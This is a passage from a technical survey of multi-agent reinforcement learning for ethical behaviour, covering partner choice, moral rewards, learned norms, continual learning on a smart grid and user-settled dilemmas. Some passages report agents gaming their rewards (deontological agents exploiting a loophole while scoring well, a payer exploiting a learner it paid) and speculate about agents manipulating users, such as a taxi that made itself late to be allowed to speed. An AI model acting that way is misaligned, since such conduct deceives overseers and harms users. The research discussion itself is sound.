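If agents can choose their partners, a defector risks having fewer games to play as well as facing retaliation. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained selfish Q-learners on the same prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every agent sees the others' last moves and picks one to play with. The chosen agent can't refuse.

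Being chosen as a partner is valuable because it brings extra games. In each round, a defector that exploits a cooperator but is never chosen earns 4, while a cooperator that chooses another cooperator and is chosen by a third earns 3 from each game, or 6 in total.

At first the agents chose partners almost at random, so cooperating did not get them picked for more games, and they learned to defect. From about episode 2,500 they increasingly picked partners that had just cooperated, and exploited them. After episode 5,000 exploitation fell as more agents adopted tit-for-tat. By episode 10,000, 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last game, and after about 15,000 episodes most games ended in mutual cooperation. When the program paired agents at random, they learned to defect and kept defecting.

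Other agents were less likely to choose a tit-for-tat player as a partner after it punished a defector, because its last move was then a defection. They saw only that move, so they couldn't distinguish justified punishment from exploitation. Unconditional cooperators avoided this penalty and at one stage earned the most, but Anastassacos and colleagues argue that cooperation would not have been stable without the tit-for-tat players.

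### Mixed populations

Partner choice worked there because every agent earned more with a cooperator. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, used a similar selection scheme with nine types of agent. Five came from their 2023 study: selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality-seeking and kind. The other four had opposite moral rewards:

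- The anti-utilitarian agent minimises the total payoff.
- The malicious deontological agent earns 5 for defecting against a partner that last cooperated.
- The inequality-seeking agent earns more when payoffs are less equal.
- The aggressive agent earns 5 whenever it defects.

Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the others. The agents used their own rewards to learn both how to play and whom to choose. The team ran each of the nine populations 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

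| Majority type | Cooperation at the end | Lower payoff in each game, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | about 70% | about 1.5 |
| Kind | about 70% | about 1.5 |
| Deontological | about 60% | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Equality-seeking | below 60% | about 1.5 |
| Anti-utilitarian | lowest of the nine | 0.5 to 1.0 |

Total payoffs followed much the same pattern as cooperation. In the populations with a 70% cooperation rate, 11 of the 16 agents (69%) had prosocial rewards, so the rate is about what we would expect if those agents cooperated without leading any others to do so.

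The deontological majority also had 11 prosocial agents but did worse because its deontological agents mostly picked anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which defected against them. The deontological agents had learned to cooperate almost all the time, but the 5-point penalty in their reward applied only to defecting against cooperators, which led them to choose defectors. They made 5% of their moves at random, and half of those were defections, so they lost an average of 0.125 points per game to accidental violations when playing with a cooperator and none when playing with a defector.

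The deontological agents earned lower game payoffs than any other type, while the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well at their expense. But the deontological agents' moral rewards were high, so a designer who monitored only those rewards would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

A small amount of self-interest might close this loophole. Suppose the agent also receives its game payoff multiplied by a weight $w$. Retaliating against a defector then earns $w$ instead of 0, and cooperating with a cooperator earns about $3w - 0.125$. The agent does better to choose cooperators if $w$ is above about 0.06, and the penalty for exploiting them still outweighs the gain if $w$ is below 5. Between these weights, the agent would play much like tit-for-tat, leaving aside the effects on later rounds. Tennant and colleagues did not test this, but they list combining moral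 and self-interested motives as future work.

Selfish agents mostly defected, even among utilitarians, where their cooperation fell to 10%. They cooperated most in the equality-seeking population, at nearly 40%. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality-seekers' cooperation rate of about 40%. Retaliation may also have contributed, since an equality-seeker gets the highest reward by matching its partner's move.

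Where selfish agents formed the majority, the other agents chose them as partners about as often as they chose anyone else, despite their defections. An agent's reputation for defecting does it little harm if some potential partners are indifferent to defection and others do better with defectors.

### Virtues in a shared commons

Agents can also cooperate too much when helping is dangerous. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) places 100 agents in BridgeWorld, where they cross bridges each day to find food and have a 10% chance of falling into the water. Agents can ask others where the food is, beg for food or call for rescue. An agent's honesty, generosity and courage determine how it responds. Each of these virtues is a number from −1 to 1. For courage, the extremes represent cowardice and recklessness. After each response, the learning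 rule strengthens or weakens the virtue involved, depending on whether the agent's reward rose or fell.

The rescue rule shows why a middle setting can be best. The strength of the current, $s$, varies at random between −1 and 1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds $s$. The attempt succeeds with probability $(1-s)/2$. If it fails, both agents die. Compared with doing nothing, the average number of lives saved is

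$$\frac{1-s}{2} - \frac{1+s}{2} = -s.$$

A rescue is therefore worth attempting only when $s$ is negative, so the best level of courage is 0. An agent with a courage of 1 attempts every rescue and, on average, saves no more lives than an agent that attempts none.

Stenseke compared three rewards with a baseline that had no learning. Some agents could also copy the virtues of an "exemplar", an agent with the same type of reward and a higher score. These are average death rates over ten runs:

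| Reward | Death rate | Death rate with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame from other agents | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Mixture of selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Praise and blame helped only a little, partly because they encouraged reckless rescues. Copying exemplars made the selfish population much worse, because the highest-scoring agents were the most successful at being selfish.

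The agents in each population all had the same type of reward, so these results show how well a group does when everyone shares an ethic. Stenseke expects self-interested freeloaders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population, but did not test this.

### Paying others to cooperate

An agent can also change another's incentives directly by transferring reward to it in exchange for cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, a transfer of slightly more than 1 is enough to secure cooperation and leaves the giver nearly 2 better off.

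Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty discovering such payments, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often several episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed a payer that takes this delay into account:

1. The agents play an episode. The payer's incentive function, a neural network, determines how much to pay each of the others for what it does.
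2. The recipients update their policies to earn more from the task and the payments together.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
4. The payer adjusts its incentive function to raise its own task return in the second episode, less the cost of its payments in the first.

If $\eta_i$ stands for the settings of payer $i$'s incentive function and $\hat\theta_j$ for recipient $j$'s updated policy, the effect of the payments on the payer's new task return $\hat J_i$ is

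$$\frac{\partial \hat J_i}{\partial \eta_i} = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\partial \hat\theta_j}{\partial \eta_i}\,\frac{\partial \hat J_i}{\partial \hat\theta_j}.$$

The first factor measures how the payments changed the recipient's policy, and the second how that change affected the payer.

In the Escape Room test, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while enough others pull a lever. Each agent pulling the lever loses 1. Two agents can earn at most 9 together, and three can earn 8 if two must pull. Groups of agents that reward one another came close to both totals, while ordinary learners failed to cooperate. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair collected significantly more than inequity-averse agents.

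The result was less fair when a paying agent met an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The payer induced the learner to cooperate and then defected against it. With the background section's payoffs, the payer could pay the learner about 1 point to cooperate and keep about 3 of its own 4 points. The learner would get 0 from the game and about 1 from the payment, hardly more than under mutual defection. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that preventing agents from using incentives to exploit others remains an open problem.

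### Punishment and learned norms

Punishment can make bad conduct unprofitable, but agents have to learn to use it. In some of McKee and colleagues' populations, agents improved their scores by learning not to punish one another but still failed to cooperate. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) found that punishment without partner choice raised cooperation only temporarily, and then free-riding increased. When agents could also choose partners, they came to prefer cooperators and agents that punished justly, and cooperation ended at a higher level. Partner choice can therefore reward punishers if others can see whom they punished and why.

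In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built an agent that learns which conduct its group punishes. All agents can see a public record of *sanctioning opportunities*, moments when one agent was close enough to hit another with a punishing beam. Each entry $(i, j, c, z)$ gives the potential punisher $i$, the target $j$, what $i$ could see ($c$), and whether $i$ punished $j$ ($z=1$) or not ($z=0$). Each agent trains a classifier on these entries to predict whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agent also has a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group.

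This produces a bandwagon effect. If a few agents happen to punish free-riders early in training, the classifiers learn the pattern and more agents punish free-riding, which makes the pattern clearer. In two collective-action problems, groups of these agents learned norms that reduced free-riding and raised the average return.

Unlike inequity aversion, the method doesn't require agents to know what rewards others receive. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the public record to gossip, which spreads news of who has misbehaved through a community. For self-driving cars, the record could be a shared database of when drivers sounded their horns. But the record is crude because it counts every unused chance to punish as approval, even if the agent just had something else to do.

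Agents may learn to enforce norms faster if they have more rules to enforce. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) describes a foraging game in which some berries are poisonous but the harm comes later. A taboo on eating them helps because the punishment comes sooner than the illness. Agents learned to punish violations and obey the taboos faster and more reliably when the game also had a taboo on a harmless berry. A later version of the work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), found that apparently pointless rules can improve a group's welfare indirectly by teaching agents how to enforce and comply with norms in general.

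The group's results improved in the middle stages of learning. This suggests that the second taboo gave the agents practice at enforcement, but it is not a reason to keep that taboo once they have learned to enforce the first.

### Norms between pedestrians and vehicles

People often follow norms they never state, which makes those norms hard to write into a reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people, who controlled a pedestrian or a vehicle at a simulated crossing. Each player started with 50 points, lost points for changing speed and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the vehicle's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

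By comparing successful encounters with failures, the team identified three principles:

- *Outcome predictability*: it soon becomes clear who will cross first. The team measured uncertainty with the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of each outcome, and added it up over the encounter.
- *Value alignment*: one player claims priority and the other yields. The measure is the sum of the players' social value orientation angles, which should be near 90°.
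- *Advantage awareness*: the player with the better starting position or speed tends to go first.

The team put these principles into a language model's prompt and trained a smaller, faster network to imitate the model's decisions. In a test with 24 new participants, this agent and its human partner scored nearly four times as much as with the basic prompt, and 43% more than pairs of people. They scored only 12% more than with a prompt that just put avoiding collisions first. An agent with the collision prompt and its partner therefore outscored pairs of people by about 28%, so much of the improvement over human pairs didn't require the three principles.

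The team also tested the principles as reward terms. Two agents learned by PPO against fixed opponents drawn at random from a pool. One received a task reward based on its progress, expected score and collision risk. The other received a similar reward with three additions:

$$+\,0.01\,\frac{\Delta W}{100} \;-\; 0.01\,\max(0,\,E - 5.27) \;-\; 0.02\,\frac{|S-90|}{90}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the two players' total expected score, $E$ is the accumulated entropy and $S$ is the sum of their angles. By the end of training, the predicted probability of a collision was about 0.05 for the agent with the norm terms and 0.15 for the agent without them. In a tournament of ten policies, the agent with the norm terms had the highest individual score and the highest combined score with its opponents.

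However, the team also doubled the weight on collision risk for the norm agent, from 0.015 to 0.03, and reduced its reward for making progress. Either change could make an agent more careful. Without a third agent that had the new weights but no norm terms, we can't tell how much the norms contributed.

The reward also represents the principles imperfectly. It has no separate term for advantage awareness, and two players with angles of 45° satisfy the value-alignment term perfectly even though neither is yielding.

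### When a stable norm is pointless or harmful

Punishment can stabilise almost any rule. If breaking a rule earns an agent a reward of 1, and each of four neighbours has a 50% chance of imposing a fine of 1, the expected fine is 2 and the agent does better by obeying. The calculation is the same whether the rule forbids poisoning a river or eating a harmless berry. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that real norms may be inefficient or discriminatory, and say that their model also captures the arbitrariness of norms. An agent trained to punish what its group punishes has no separate standard for deciding whether the group is right.

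*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) found in simulations that groups with many pointless ("silly") rules were less likely to collapse when their members suddenly and wrongly came to doubt that others would punish violations. This is plausibly because such rules give agents frequent chances to see that others still enforce rules. But the benefit appeared only when following and enforcing the silly rules placed little burden on agents, so the finding doesn't justify burdensome ones.

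This defence doesn't extend to norms that harm some members of the group. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* studied populations with a majority and a minority group, in which agents decide whether to cooperate based on one another's reputations. Whether cooperation was fair depended on the norms for judging behaviour within and between the groups. Independent learners reached fair cooperation under a narrower set of norms than the equilibrium analysis suggested. A high rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that a norm is fair to everyone.

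The pedestrian study has a similar problem. Vehicles were more likely to cross first even from equal starting conditions, and the team linked this to the vehicles' smaller penalty for a collision. So the team prompted the language model to be more assertive when controlling the vehicle and more cautious when controlling the pedestrian. This reduces collisions, but it gives priority to the party that loses less in one. A designer who thinks pedestrians should go first because they are more vulnerable would have to reward that separately, since vehicles tended to go first in the recorded behaviour.

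## Adapting when norms or circumstances change

A neighbourhood that once required its buildings only to save energy may later require them to share it fairly as well, and habits that suit the summer may cause shortages in winter. An agent that learned under the old reward or conditions then has to learn again. Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, deals with both kinds of change and tries two approaches, one where agents never stop learning and another where they learn many possible trade-offs in advance and their users choose among them.

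### Why training resists change

Q-learning is guaranteed to reach correct estimates only if its learning rate shrinks. One standard choice is a rate of $1/n$ for the $n$th update, which makes each estimate an average of everything the agent has observed so far. Suppose an agent has earned 5 from an action 10,000 times, and a new norm then changes the reward to −5. If the alternative earns 0 and only immediate rewards count, the agent needs another 10,000 tries before the average falls to 0 and it changes its behaviour. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it would need seven tries.

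Agents also usually explore less as training continues. In Tennant and colleagues' pairings of moral agents, the share of random moves fell to zero over 10,000 rounds. This makes new rewards harder to learn than new penalties. An agent receives a new penalty for a habitual action at once and starts to lower its estimate of that action's value, but it never discovers a new reward for an action it stopped trying long ago.

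Many systems stop learning once they are in use. One example is multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). During training, a shared network called the critic receives every agent's observations, actions and rewards and estimates how good the actions are, while each agent has its own network for choosing actions. The designers then freeze the networks, and each agent acts only on its own observations. *Learning behaviours*, a chapter of Chaput's thesis, argues that this design is poorly suited to changing norms because frozen agents can't adapt, and continuing the shared training would mean continuing to pool private data about the people the agents serve.

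### Agents that never stop learning

Chaput and colleagues designed two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, that learn for as long as they run. Both extend a 2002 algorithm by Andrew James Smith. They keep the Q-table but make it usable for situations and actions measured as quantities, such as amounts of energy, which would otherwise require millions of table entries.

They do this with *self-organising maps*. A self-organising map is a grid of points, called neurons, each of which stores a list of numbers, its *prototype*. When a new example $D$ arrives, the program finds the neuron $u$ with the nearest prototype and moves that prototype towards the example. It also moves the prototypes of nearby neurons on the grid, but less:

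$$W_v \leftarrow W_v + \alpha\,\theta(u,v)\,(D - W_v)$$

Here $W_v$ is the prototype of neuron $v$, and $\theta(u,v)$ is 1 for the nearest neuron and falls towards 0 for distant ones. The prototypes gradually spread out over the kinds of examples that occur.

Each agent has one map for situations and another for actions. In the best version of QSOM, the first map had 144 neurons and the second had 9, so the Q-table between them needed only 1,296 entries. At every step the agent goes through this procedure:

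1. It finds the prototype situation $s$ nearest to its current observations.
2. It picks one of the nine prototype actions at random, favouring those with higher entries in the Q-table. The probability of picking action $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{Q(s,j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{Q(s,k)/\tau}}.$$

3. It adds random noise to every number in the prototype action and carries out the result.
4. It receives a reward $r$, reaches a new situation $s'$ and checks whether $r + \gamma \max_{j'} Q(s',j') > Q(s,j)$. If so, the noisy action did better than expected, and the program moves the prototype action towards it. If not, the prototype stays where it is.
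5. It updates the Q-table in the usual way, with smaller corrections for neighbouring situations and actions.
6. It moves the prototype situation towards what it observed.

Suppose a prototype action consumes half of a building's maximum, or 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent tries 0.60 instead and does better than expected. At the tuned learning rate of 0.2, the prototype moves to 0.52.

The temperature $\tau$ in step 2 controls how often the agent picks an action that looks worse. At QSOM's tuned value of 0.4, an agent with entries of 2 and 1 picks the lower one 7.6% of the time. At 0.1 it would do so about once in 22,000 choices. (In the formula that Chaput and colleagues print, $\tau$ stands outside the exponential and cancels out, presumably by mistake.)

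Designers normally lower the temperature, the learning rates and the reach of $\theta$ over time so that the policy settles. Chaput and colleagues keep them all constant. QDSOM also uses a "dynamic" map, in which a prototype moves a larger fraction of the way toward an example that is further away. As a result, the map changes a lot in unfamiliar situations and barely changes in familiar ones.

The disadvantage is that the agents never act entirely on what they have learned. They keep picking actions with lower entries, and the noise in step 3 is large. If the tuned setting of 0.06 is the variance of this noise, as the description implies, a typical change is about a quarter of a parameter's range. An agent that explores this way will still break prohibitions occasionally, however long it trains. A filter like Neufeld's could limit exploration to permitted actions, but someone would have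 to update it whenever the norms change.

The check in step 4 can also give wrong results just after a change. Suppose the reward has been a steady 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the Q-table entries have settled at 9. If the best possible reward under the new norm is 0.6, even the ideal new action scores only $0.6 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.7$ and fails the check. The agent can't improve its prototype actions until the entries have fallen, though this shouldn't take long at QSOM's Q-table learning rate of 0.6. If rewards rise instead, almost any noisy action passes, and the prototypes drift for a while.

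### The smart-grid test

Chaput and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated smart grid in which a neighbourhood's buildings share the output of a small hydroelectric plant. Each building also produces a little energy and can trade with the national grid, which uses more polluting sources. Energy is scarce most of the time. One version of the neighbourhood has 20 households, 5 offices and a school, and a larger version has 100 buildings.

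Each building is a separate learner. It observes 11 numbers: eight shared by all buildings, such as the hour and the energy available, and three private, such as the charge in its battery. It sets six quantities, including how much energy to use from the grid, use from its battery, buy and sell. The buildings' energy needs come from American consumption records. In the yearly version, these needs vary with the seasons, so circumstances change even if the norms don't. The daily version repeats the same average day.

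The hardest test changed the reward twice:

- Before step 2,000, the reward depended only on limiting over-consumption.
- From step 2,000, it was the average of over-consumption and equity, both calculated as difference rewards.
- From step 6,000, it was the average of over-consumption, equity and the building's own comfort.

The baselines were MADDPG and its single-agent version, DDPG, in which every building trains its own pair of networks. Each score below is the neighbourhood's average reward per step over the whole run, averaged over ten runs with 26 buildings. The best possible score is about 1.

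| Demand | Reward | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Changes twice | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Yearly | Over-consumption only | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Daily | Changes twice | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Daily | Over-consumption only | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Daily | Equity only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

QSOM scored highest on the changing reward in every version of the test. With 100 buildings and yearly demand, the scores were lower but in the same order, at 0.83, 0.77, 0.71 and 0.62.

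A higher score on a changing reward doesn't mean that a learner adapts better. With yearly demand, QSOM's lead over DDPG was larger when the reward never changed (0.19) than when it did (0.12), so QSOM may simply have been the better learner. The daily results are better evidence that QSOM adapts better, because the two were about equal on over-consumption and on equity, but QSOM led by 0.07 when the reward changed. With 100 buildings, DDPG did as well as QSOM on each part separately but scored 0.09 lower on the changing reward. Part of that gap could still come from balancing several aims at once. Training both algorithms on the final three-part reward from the start would show how much.

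Chaput and colleagues also chose every algorithm's settings by its score on this changing reward, with yearly demand and 26 buildings. That is fair to the rival algorithms, but it means the results in the first row of the table come from the same conditions used to tune the algorithms. In practice, a designer can't tune an agent for a change in norms that hasn't happened yet.

Averages over a whole run also hide how long recovery takes. Suppose a learner's score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 for 500 steps after each of two changes in a 10,000-step run. Its average falls by only 0.04, but if each step is an hour, the neighbourhood has put up with unfair or wasteful behaviour for about six weeks in total. Chaput and colleagues plotted the rewards over time but didn't measure recovery.

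A learner can even benefit from a change without adapting to it. With yearly demand, MADDPG scored 0.37 on over-consumption alone and 0.54 on equity alone, but 0.63 on the changing reward, probably because buildings that consume too much are comfortable and the reward includes comfort from step 6,000. MADDPG was a weak baseline in other ways too. It trains on a memory of past steps and their rewards, which was tuned to hold 50,000 steps. Unless the experimenters cleared this memory, it still contained every reward given under the earlier norms after the last change.

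The changes were also mild. Like Chaput's later tests with judging agents, the experiment added considerations but never reversed one. Adding comfort partly conflicts with what agents had learned before, because a building that consumed nothing could do perfectly well on over-consumption. But limiting over-consumption remained good throughout, and an agent could keep most of its learned behavior.

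Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the algorithms in only one environment and that the buildings can't coordinate. For example, a building may usually charge its battery at 3 a.m. because demand is low, but it can't find out that a neighbour urgently needs the energy that night.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A constant learning rate is enough to keep a tabular agent adapting, because each update moves a table entry by the same fraction of the error however long the agent has been learning. Neural networks, however, may become worse at learning a new objective after long training on an earlier one, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In a 2024 *Nature* article, Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO while changing the ground's friction every two million steps. With standard PPO, the robot's performance eventually collapsed.

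*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) traced much of this to shrinking exploration. When an agent's actions are quantities, such as the force on a joint, PPO usually learns an average action and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Training tends to reduce $\sigma$ as the agent improves. The paper proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the gradient used to update the network grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. The curvature of the objective grows like $1/\sigma^2$, so a learning rate that was once safe becomes too large.

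A repeat of the friction experiment used 100 random starting points. Standard PPO did as well as one of the successful remedies when its $\sigma$ was made to follow the same course over time as that remedy's. Lowering the learning rate as $\sigma$ shrank prevented the collapse but didn't restore the ability to adapt. Robots trained this way earned rewards of slightly over 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the methods that worked.

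In a second experiment, they trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, locked one of its joints and continued training. When they reset $\sigma$ to its original value, the arm learned to manage without the joint within 100 rounds of training. On a real arm, the policy trained with the reset scored 0.045 on average over 50 targets, while those trained without it scored about −0.01. They tested only one policy per method on the real arm.

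These results support Chaput and colleagues' decision to keep exploration constant. They also suggest that a designer could instead use less exploration by letting the noise shrink and restoring it after a change, provided someone notices the change. The theory covers only actions that are quantities, so it may not apply to agents that choose from a short list of moves, as in the gathering game.

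A network's ability to keep learning also depends on how abruptly its objective changes. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained networks on a series of tasks that used the same images with randomly changed labels. With abrupt changes, one network's accuracy on its training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When they moved from each set of labels to the next in 50 small stages, accuracy stayed close to perfect.

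The smart grid's changes each took effect in a single step. At step 2,000, for example, the weight on over-consumption fell from 1 to 0.5. A designer could instead phase in a new norm over several hundred steps. This remains to be tested in reinforcement learning, since Liu and Mou studied images and text. The agents would also still partly follow the old norm during the transition, which would be unacceptable if the new norm forbade something dangerous.

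In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to the observations and actions of simulated robots. On harder tasks, the noise could make networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, more quickly. On easier tasks, it could help them keep it. The loss was greatest early in training. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to train agents on today's norms and update them later, because the agents may lose much of their plasticity before the first update.

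Agents built on language models can adapt without changes to their networks, by revising their beliefs about a norm as they interact with others. *NormGym* (2026) found that these agents made most of their revisions early and then stopped improving, although they continued to break norms. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. One model kept a mistaken belief while other agents made 173 compliant moves that contradicted it, and revised the belief only after breaking the norm itself. Such agents would therefore learn about a changed norm mainly by violating it.

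### Learning the trade-offs in advance

Sometimes people change only their priorities among moral values the agent already knows. The agent has nothing to relearn if it has prepared for the new priorities. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' convex hull already contains the best policy for every ranking, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' network takes the weights as an input. But someone has to express the new priorities as a ranking or weights. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin object that weights are often hard to understand and don't depend on the situation. A household's priorities, for example, might change from cost by day to comfort at night, when energy is cheaper.

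Their method asks users to choose between actions instead, and only when moral values conflict. Chaput describes it in full in the thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*. The method extends QSOM and QDSOM by keeping a separate entry in the Q-table for each moral value, because scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as scores of 1 and 0.

In the initial training phase, five learners, which Chaput calls exploration profiles, each search for a different kind of action. One gives all four moral values equal weight, and each of the others gives 0.9 to one value and about 0.033 to each of the rest. The weights only determine which noisy actions a learner keeps, not which action an agent finally takes. During this phase, the learners always try the action they have tried least often in the current situation, because otherwise a user might later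 have to compare a well-tested action with one that did well once by luck. The five sets of actions and estimates are then combined and frozen.

An estimate of 6 is hard for a user to interpret, partly because the estimates grow as training continues. The program therefore also calculates what each estimate would be if every reward had been 1, the maximum, and reports the actual estimate as a percentage of that maximum. An action with an estimate of 6 achieves 86% of what is possible if the maximum is 7, but only 55% if it is 11.

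Users set a threshold for each moral value. An action is acceptable if it reaches all the thresholds, and the agent faces a *dilemma* if none of the actions worth considering (those on the Pareto front) is acceptable. Suppose a user requires 80% for comfort and 75% for sustainability, and the agent has three options:

| Action | Comfort | Sustainability | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consume a lot | 90% | 60% | No |
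| Consume a moderate amount | 78% | 78% | No |
| Consume little | 70% | 90% | No |

This is a dilemma, so the agent asks the user. If the user lowered the comfort threshold to 75%, the moderate action would be acceptable and the agent would take it without asking.

Chaput initially defined a dilemma as any situation in which no single action was at least as good as all the others on every moral value. Every situation met this definition. For example, an action that scores 0.9 on all four values doesn't beat one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the rest.

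### Letting users settle dilemmas

When the agent meets a new dilemma, a screen shows the available actions, along with each action's quantities and its score on every moral value. To keep the list short, the program removes near-duplicates, which are actions that differ by less than 3% on every quantity. The user picks an action and defines a *context* by setting an upper and a lower limit for each of the 11 observations. In any later dilemma that falls within those limits, the agent takes the same action without asking.

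Chaput asked users to set the boundaries between groups of dilemmas after two automatic methods failed. The first grouped dilemmas together when all five learners classified the situation the same way, but this produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, more than half of which occurred only once. The second, a clustering algorithm, created far too many groups. People may also see boundaries that a distance measure would miss. For example, a one-minute difference in the middle of the night hardly matters, but a fall in comfort from 50% to 49% might.

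The only test with a real user ran for 10,000 steps, with Chaput as the user. The thresholds were so high that every step was a dilemma, yet the agent had to ask Chaput only 42 times, mostly within the first 50 steps. The second context covered about 400 later steps, and the third about 800. Removing near-duplicate options cut the number on screen from 8–25 to 2–6.

The count of 42 shows that the method needn't overwhelm a user, but it reveals little about the quality of the agent's decisions. A user could reduce the count to one by setting every limit as wide as possible, and the agent would then do the same thing all year. Because the best options vary with the situation, an action that was a sensible compromise when the user chose it may be worse than another on every moral value elsewhere in the same wide context. Asking the user afterwards to review a random sample of the automatic decisions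 would have been a better test. Chaput also designed simulated users, such as an "activist ecologist" who gives up comfort when sustainability falls too low, but the chapter reports results only from the session with a real user.

Switching between prepared trade-offs and learning without end suit different kinds of change:

| What changes | Agents that never stop learning | Agents that learned trade-offs in advance |
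|---|---|---|
| Priorities among known moral values | Relearn gradually from the new reward | Change as soon as a user edits a threshold or a choice |
| The list of moral values | Learn the new one once the reward includes it | Need another training phase |
| The environment | Adapt gradually | Rely on outdated estimates until the next training phase |

Chaput sees the frozen actions as an important limitation, and suggests alternating between training and use, or letting agents learn while in use. The second option would bring back the problem of comparing well-tested actions with new ones. Chaput also suggests storing the user's reason instead of the action, for example "choose whatever gives the most comfort". Such a rule would still make sense after retraining replaced all the actions.

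### Who may change the norms

In the smart-grid experiments, the researchers changed the reward, whereas in the dilemma method, each user sets the norms for one agent. This respects people's differences but works less well when the norm concerns other people. For example, a household that sets its threshold for inclusiveness at 0 affects neighbours who had no say. Each user can reasonably decide personal trade-offs, such as comfort against cost, but norms for sharing need a procedure that includes everyone who shares.

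Methods that learn from how other people or agents behave can give influence to people or agents nobody chose. For example, when agents learn from a public record of punishments, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' method, a small group that repeatedly punished something harmless might teach everyone else to disapprove of it.

The learner can't distinguish a legitimate change in its rewards from a corrupted one, because it receives only a different number in either case. Fast adaptation makes this more dangerous. At QSOM's learning rate of 0.6, an entry moves 94% of the way to a new target in three updates, whether the new rewards come from a public decision or from someone who has broken into the system. Averaging over an agent's whole history makes it much harder to corrupt, but hinders legitimate corrections just as much.

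*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses a similar trade-off in an evolutionary model, where agents multiply according to how the environment rewards their actions. Accumulated experience made socially learned conduct harder to reverse. This is useful when the pressure to change comes from a setting that rewards only finishing the task, but it would also delay a justified reform. The paper concludes that learning can't replace every prohibition, and that the right balance between the two depends on how harmful violations are and how uncertain people's judgements are. Designers could apply this by keeping a few prohibitions outside the learned policy, where only an authorised person can change them, and letting the agent learn the rest.

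Agents can also manipulate their users. Chaput points out that showing users what the agents can achieve would help them set realistic thresholds, but might also lead them to "reduce the desirable to the automatable". Chaput's method doesn't reward the agent for lowering people's standards. However, an agent that learned from its users' approval would have an incentive to make them easier to please, much as Alcaraz's taxi made itself late so that it was allowed to speed.

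To tell moral change from manipulation, people therefore have to look at who asked for the change, whether those affected knew the relevant facts and could refuse, and whether the agent helped bring it about. Popularity is an unreliable test because a majority can adopt a norm that harms a minority, and many moral reforms were unpopular at first. A stronger sign of manipulation is that people withdraw their support once they learn how they came to give it.

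Designers can make such questions easier to answer by recording who changed a reward and why, and by delaying major changes until people have seen in simulation how the retrained agents behave. These are sensible precautions, but neither the smart-grid experiments nor Chaput's session as a user included anyone trying to corrupt the norms. The smart grid would be a convenient place to start testing this, because each building's equity reward depends on everyone's comfort. Researchers could let one building report false figures and measure how far the others' behaviour shifts in its favour.

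## Carrying ethical behaviour over to situations not seen in training

A Q-learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma has learned nothing about cooperation in general. Its table stores a value for each move in situations such as "we both chose move 1 last round", and the values for move 1 are higher than those for move 2. In a new game where move 1 harms the other player, the agent will keep choosing move 1 until new rewards correct the table. The table is useless for a problem with different states, such as sharing energy. The neural-network agents in the gathering games can handle a new arrangement of apples, but their inputs and outputs are still specific to one game.

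Because language models take in and produce text, the same model can read the rules of a game and choose a move, or read a customer's email and choose a reply. Training it in one setting may therefore change what it does in others. Designers hope that ethical behaviour will carry over, but selfish behaviour can carry over too.

### Fine-tuning a language model on moral rewards

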